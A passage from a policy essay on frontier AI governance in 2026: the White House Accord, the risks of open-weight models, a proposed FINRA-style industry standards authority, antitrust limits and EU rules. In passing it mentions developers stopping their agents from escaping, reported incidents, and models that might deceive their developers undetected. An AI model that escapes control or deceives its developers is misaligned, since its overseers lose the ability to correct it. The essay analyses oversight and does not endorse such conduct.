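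METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which presents the results of that pilot, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers still cannot see the redacted material, but they know whether METR thinks it matters. Other evaluators could copy this simple safeguard.

### The developers outside the pledge

The leading American frontier developers signed the White House Accord, but its coverage is narrower than that of the Seoul commitments of 2024. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder, and executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed at Seoul, as had France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.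 DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed neither pledge.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. The White House Accord is a producer pledge, so if a signatory stops its own agents from escaping, the public is safer whatever other companies do. Its coverage looks good for that purpose, because all three developers whose disclosures preceded the pledge signed it. But other developers may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them, or not noticed them because their monitoring is weaker.

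Misuse by customers is a different problem. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it, just as someone who wants to buy dangerous DNA needs only one company that does not screen orders. Six careful developers could not prevent this misuse if a seventh offered an equally capable model without safeguards.

Open-weight models make this problem worse. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, but users can easily remove such safeguards from an open-weight model, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* explains. The developer also cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

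In December 2025 DeepSeek released v3.2, an open-weight model that it claimed was only slightly behind the best American ones. The accompanying documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders could not check. The publication Transformer thought v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but a later model might be.

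Signing the White House Accord would not fully solve this. Meta and Nvidia signed it, and both have published open-weight models. They can monitor such a model during training, but not how strangers use it on their own computers. The signatories promised to monitor models during deployment, but the published wording does not explain how that applies to open weights.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the most capable models. Suppose a signatory finds in January that its newest model can give real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and holds it back until July to build safeguards. If the estimate applies to that skill, anyone could download an open model with about the same ability in May, so the six-month delay would protect the public for only about four months.

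Four months would still be useful. The signatory could warn software companies about the weaknesses its model had found, and the companies could fix many of them before attackers had a comparable model. Defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccines, usually take much longer. The lag may be longer for some dangerous skills than for general ability, in which case the pledge would give defenders more time.

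By the same estimate, if the signatories all stopped improving their models and open developers kept up their pace, open models would catch up in about four months, which limits how long the signatories could slow down together. The open developers might also slow down, since they learn a lot from the leading companies' work. But a signatory deciding whether to delay a model cannot count on that, and would face much the same collective action problem that Anthropic cited in February when it dropped its promise to pause.

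## Plans for a permanent AI standards body

The White House Accord lets each company pick its own auditor and does not specify what the auditor should test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent organisation that could settle both questions for much of the industry. OpenAI has confirmed the work in outline, but nearly all the details come from unnamed sources, including the tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The planned body is modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine American stockbrokers or bar them from the business. Federal law gives FINRA that power, but no such law would support the AI body.

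### From an essay to a reported plan

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body to test the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. The industry would provide most of the funding. Developers would at first hand over their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before release in the United States.

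In the voluntary stage, companies would hand over models at most thirty days before launch, so a company could do so the day before and still comply. The developers would also help write the early tests. Later, the standards body would write its own tests and keep them secret, which would stop companies from tuning their models to pass.

In his essay, Hassabis says the board would include independent experts. He told Axios that he wanted independent members to have a majority and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

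The companies had a practical reason to want a fixed procedure. In June, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, saw merit in it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a release from the agency's first day.

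The government was also interested at first. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that officials were considering a body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that the talks had been under way since July. It quotes a blog post in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would help build a voluntary scheme "with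 or without government support". He said industry standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them.

The rest is less certain. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. According to the summary of the reported plan in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice and support outside organisations that test models before release.

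The planners had not agreed on whether the authority should test models itself. Some thought it should, because they doubted that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had enough resources to test them thoroughly.

The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and the companies do not seem to have published a membership list, budget, board or set of powers for it. Signatories of the White House Accord were due to hire their auditors by 31 December, so they probably had to choose them before the authority could say which auditors were qualified.

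The people under discussion included Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, both former White House officials, for chief executive, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, for chair. Experts without ties to the industry will be hard to find. Among the possible scientific advisers, for example, Beth Barnes runs METR, which would be subject to any rules the authority made for evaluators, and Paul Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

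### What FINRA can do

The United States has supervised its financial markets partly through self-regulatory organisations since 1934. Thomas (2026), in the Lawfare article *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes one of these organisations, FINRA. A company can choose which stock exchange to list its shares on, but a brokerage has to join FINRA to trade securities for customers. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees give FINRA a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as much as the SEC's.

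FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and the supervision of employees. Major changes need the SEC's approval after a period of public comment, a process that often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC also requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

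FINRA's staff examine the firms and investigate suspected violations. They can seek fines, repayment to customers, suspension or a permanent ban. A firm that thinks it has been treated unfairly can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

A voluntary AI body could get some of these powers by contract. Developers could agree to inspections and fines and let an arbitrator settle disputes, as clothing brands did in the Bangladesh Accord. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and usually only until it expires. FINRA can end a brokerage's business by expelling it, whereas a developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models.

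| | FINRA | The planned AI authority, as reported | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerages | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers above a set size |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | No government agency | A new federal agency |
| Checks | FINRA examines its members | Outside testers; its own testing undecided | The body itself or outside auditors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and permanent bans | Not announced | Fines, suspension of a model and, in extreme cases, closure |

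The type of penalty matters as much as having one. According to Kahn, Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. As a hypothetical example, if skipping a month of tests earned an AI developer an extra $100 million, a $5 million fine would not deter it, even if the authority caught it every time. An order to withdraw the model probably would, because the developer would lose the revenue it had skipped the tests to earn.

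### Thomas's proposal for supervised self-regulation

Thomas wants Congress to give an AI body the powers that FINRA has. A new federal agency would supervise the body, and every developer above a certain size would have to join. The size test could use computing power, revenue or research spending. Thomas suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association. When he wrote in April, every major American developer except xAI was a member.

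Each member company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Safety staff on loan from the companies would help write the rules, since they know the models best. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties, partly because the American constitution limits how much government power Congress can give private organisations.

In Thomas's example, a new model scores above a danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results. If the results are bad, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the body can suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency can sue if the body does nothing.

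Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because a careful company would fall behind careless ones. Compulsory membership answers that argument, since Thomas's plan would require all American rivals to run the same tests. Kahn points out that even a mandatory system would miss a model that a foreign government developed for its own military, since that government would not care about selling it in the United States.

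### Would the companies control it?

Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could use the label to warn investors about high-risk brokerages, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but zero is strikingly low for an industry of that size.

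The Nasdaq pricing scandal of the early 1990s is older but more relevant to a body founded by competitors. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, and economists noticed in 1994 that they hardly ever used the odd eighths for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at customers' expense. The dealers' self-regulatory organisation, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped it. The SEC then required the organisation to give outsiders more seats on its board.

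Thomas uses that episode to argue that supervised self-regulation can be repaired. He also argues that companies can capture any regulator, and that AI developers already influence policy through private lobbying, which is harder to monitor than public rulemaking. The agency could follow each member closely because there would be perhaps a dozen of them.

Having so few members is also a weakness. Losing one brokerage's fees would barely affect FINRA, but if three companies shared the cost of an AI authority equally, losing one would remove a third of its budget. The ability to leave would therefore give each company considerable power over the authority. Thomas's plan would remove that threat by making fees compulsory. A voluntary body could reduce it by collecting several years' fees in advance, though that would make companies more reluctant to join.

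In the Nasdaq scandal, a government agency with power over the dealers' organisation forced it to change. The reported plan lacks an equivalent, because nobody outside the AI industry would have that power over a purely voluntary authority. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, as saying that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Bengio also called for independent audits.

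### Exclusion of rivals and slow rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was over who writes them. Consistent with that position, Cohere joined OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other companies in November in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to common technical standards and some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed, so only two of the three companies planning the new authority have joined the pledge.

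Thomas thinks the danger to competition is small, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power and compliance would add little to that. This is convincing about cost, but the content of the rules could also harm competition. For example, the authority might require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers could easily comply. The rule would shut out competitors that publish their weights, which cannot withdraw a model once it is released, even though it might well be justified on safety grounds. Public comment and an agency's approval would let those competitors object before such a rule took effect. Hassabis suggested giving open-source representatives seats on the board, which would also help if they had enough votes.

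Rules may also go out of date. Thomas would let the body update test questions and danger thresholds immediately, as FINRA does with minor changes, and would send larger changes through a few months of review. This is much faster than Congress, but developers release new models every few months, so a major rule could still take effect one model too late. Companies could also argue over whether a change was minor. A voluntary authority could move faster because it would need no outside approval, though it would have to persuade its members to accept changes that cost them money.

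### What nuclear power and aviation had

The American nuclear industry policed itself successfully under conditions that exist only partly in AI. It had experienced peer inspectors, a regulator that could shut down a plant, and member companies that at first had little to gain from each other's problems.

AI companies share some of the damage when one of them has an accident, as when the incidents of mid-2026 led to demands for rules on all of them. But a business that stops trusting one developer's model can switch to another's fairly quickly, so an accident may also bring a competitor new customers. AI companies therefore have less reason to help each other improve than nuclear companies had.

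They also know much less about what safe practice looks like. An inspector borrowed from Google would have as much trouble with Anthropic's inconclusive biological tests as Anthropic does. The inspector could still spot weak computer security or a monitoring system whose output nobody reads, so peer review might begin with those.

Insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. Insurers can charge a badly run nuclear station more, but Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Governments have to cover losses above that. An AI developer also has reason to underinsure against a possible catastrophe if the losses would far exceed its assets, because it could go bankrupt instead of paying.

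The aviation industry has learned a great deal from near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA began pooling safety data, and they reported in 2008 that the risk of death on American commercial flights had fallen by 83% in ten years. They could see whether their efforts were working because airlines fly millions of flights a year and crashes are hard to hide. AI companies could copy the reporting system now, starting with the planned authority's incident guidelines. Measuring the result would be harder, since a model's attempt to deceive its developer may go undetected.

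The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because they understand new aircraft better than officials do. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that employees had misled the FAA about the flight-control software involved. The FAA had a trained staff and full legal authority, but still depended too much on what the company told it. An AI authority that relied on developers' staff would have the same problem, with fewer ways to check what they told it.

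### What American antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal regardless of the justification, chiefly those that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason.

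Safety standards normally get this second, more lenient treatment. A 2004 law confirms that the rule of reason applies to standards organisations. If those that have notified the government lose a case, they pay only actual damages instead of the usual triple. But the law doesn't cover participating companies, and it requires the organisation to be open and to balance the interests of those affected, so a body run by three founders might struggle to qualify.

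Companies can also break the law by manipulating a standard. Gomez's fear that large companies could use safety rules against competitors has a precedent from the 1980s, when makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the organisation that wrote the code and vote against the plastic. In 1988 the US Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust liability.

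Good intentions are not a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition serves the public, and only Congress can make exceptions.

An agreement to delay a product carries more antitrust risk than an agreement on how to test it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting it. AI companies would be delaying a product that might harm the public, not equipment that would protect it, but a court could still see both as agreements to compete less.

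Suppose three developers agree not to sell any model until an outside evaluator has tested it for cyberattack skills. Each can still finish as fast as it can, and a court would probably weigh the agreement's benefits. If they agree instead that none of them will release a new model before June, customers lose any competition to release first. A company that decides on its own to wait until June breaks no antitrust law.

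This distinction explains an apparent disagreement between the companies. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption that would let the companies coordinate on safety, and that lawyers have warned that coordination could count as restricting output. Lehane said no exemption was necessary, but both men could be right. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that Amodei had called for slower development, whereas OpenAI's talks with its rivals seemed to concern safety cooperation and not a general slowdown.

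*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. They will have to show an actual agreement, since companies can lawfully express the same opinion or act alike without one. The case may be weak, but it gives each company's lawyers a reason to be careful about what their company says to the others.

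Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. It has reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. As described, it would help companies warn each other but would not cover a joint delay. The slowdown that Hassabis suggested the standards body might coordinate would need wider protection. Thomas's plan provides it, because FINRA's place in federal law lets rival brokerages agree on standards of conduct. Informal encouragement from the White House would not be enough, because officials' approval does not exempt companies from the Sherman Act.

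### How law can support private checks

Congress is considering compulsory testing. InfoCom says one bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been working on another that would let the commerce secretary order safety tests before release. Meanwhile, states and the European Union have tried different ways of combining private checks with public law.

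Under California's SB 813, as Thomas described it in April when it was still a bill, a state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations". A developer that volunteered for a check by one of them and passed would gain some protection from liability. This gives companies a reason to join that most pledges lack, but a developer that expects to fail can stay out. Developers may also prefer whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy, as palm oil growers can, so much depends on how readily the commission would take away a lax verifier's licence.

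The 2025 version of a second Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. A public register would make it harder for an auditor with a record of misconduct to find clients unaware of it, but it would not by itself show whether an auditor's findings were accurate.

Illinois has chosen to require audits, so companies cannot opt out. Gujarat's experience suggests that requiring audits is not enough if companies still choose and pay their auditors.

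The European Union uses a voluntary code to fill in the details of a binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements. Companies can follow the code to show that they are obeying the Act, and those that refuse have to satisfy the European Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

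That chapter generally requires outside evaluators, chosen by the developer, to test a model for severe risks. Developers can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while so few organisations can do the work, but it gives developers little reason to search hard.

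However, the Act lets the Commission check for itself by demanding documents and appointing independent experts to test a model. If necessary, the Commission can order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion. Refusing to sign the code does not exempt Meta from these powers, because the duties come from the Act.
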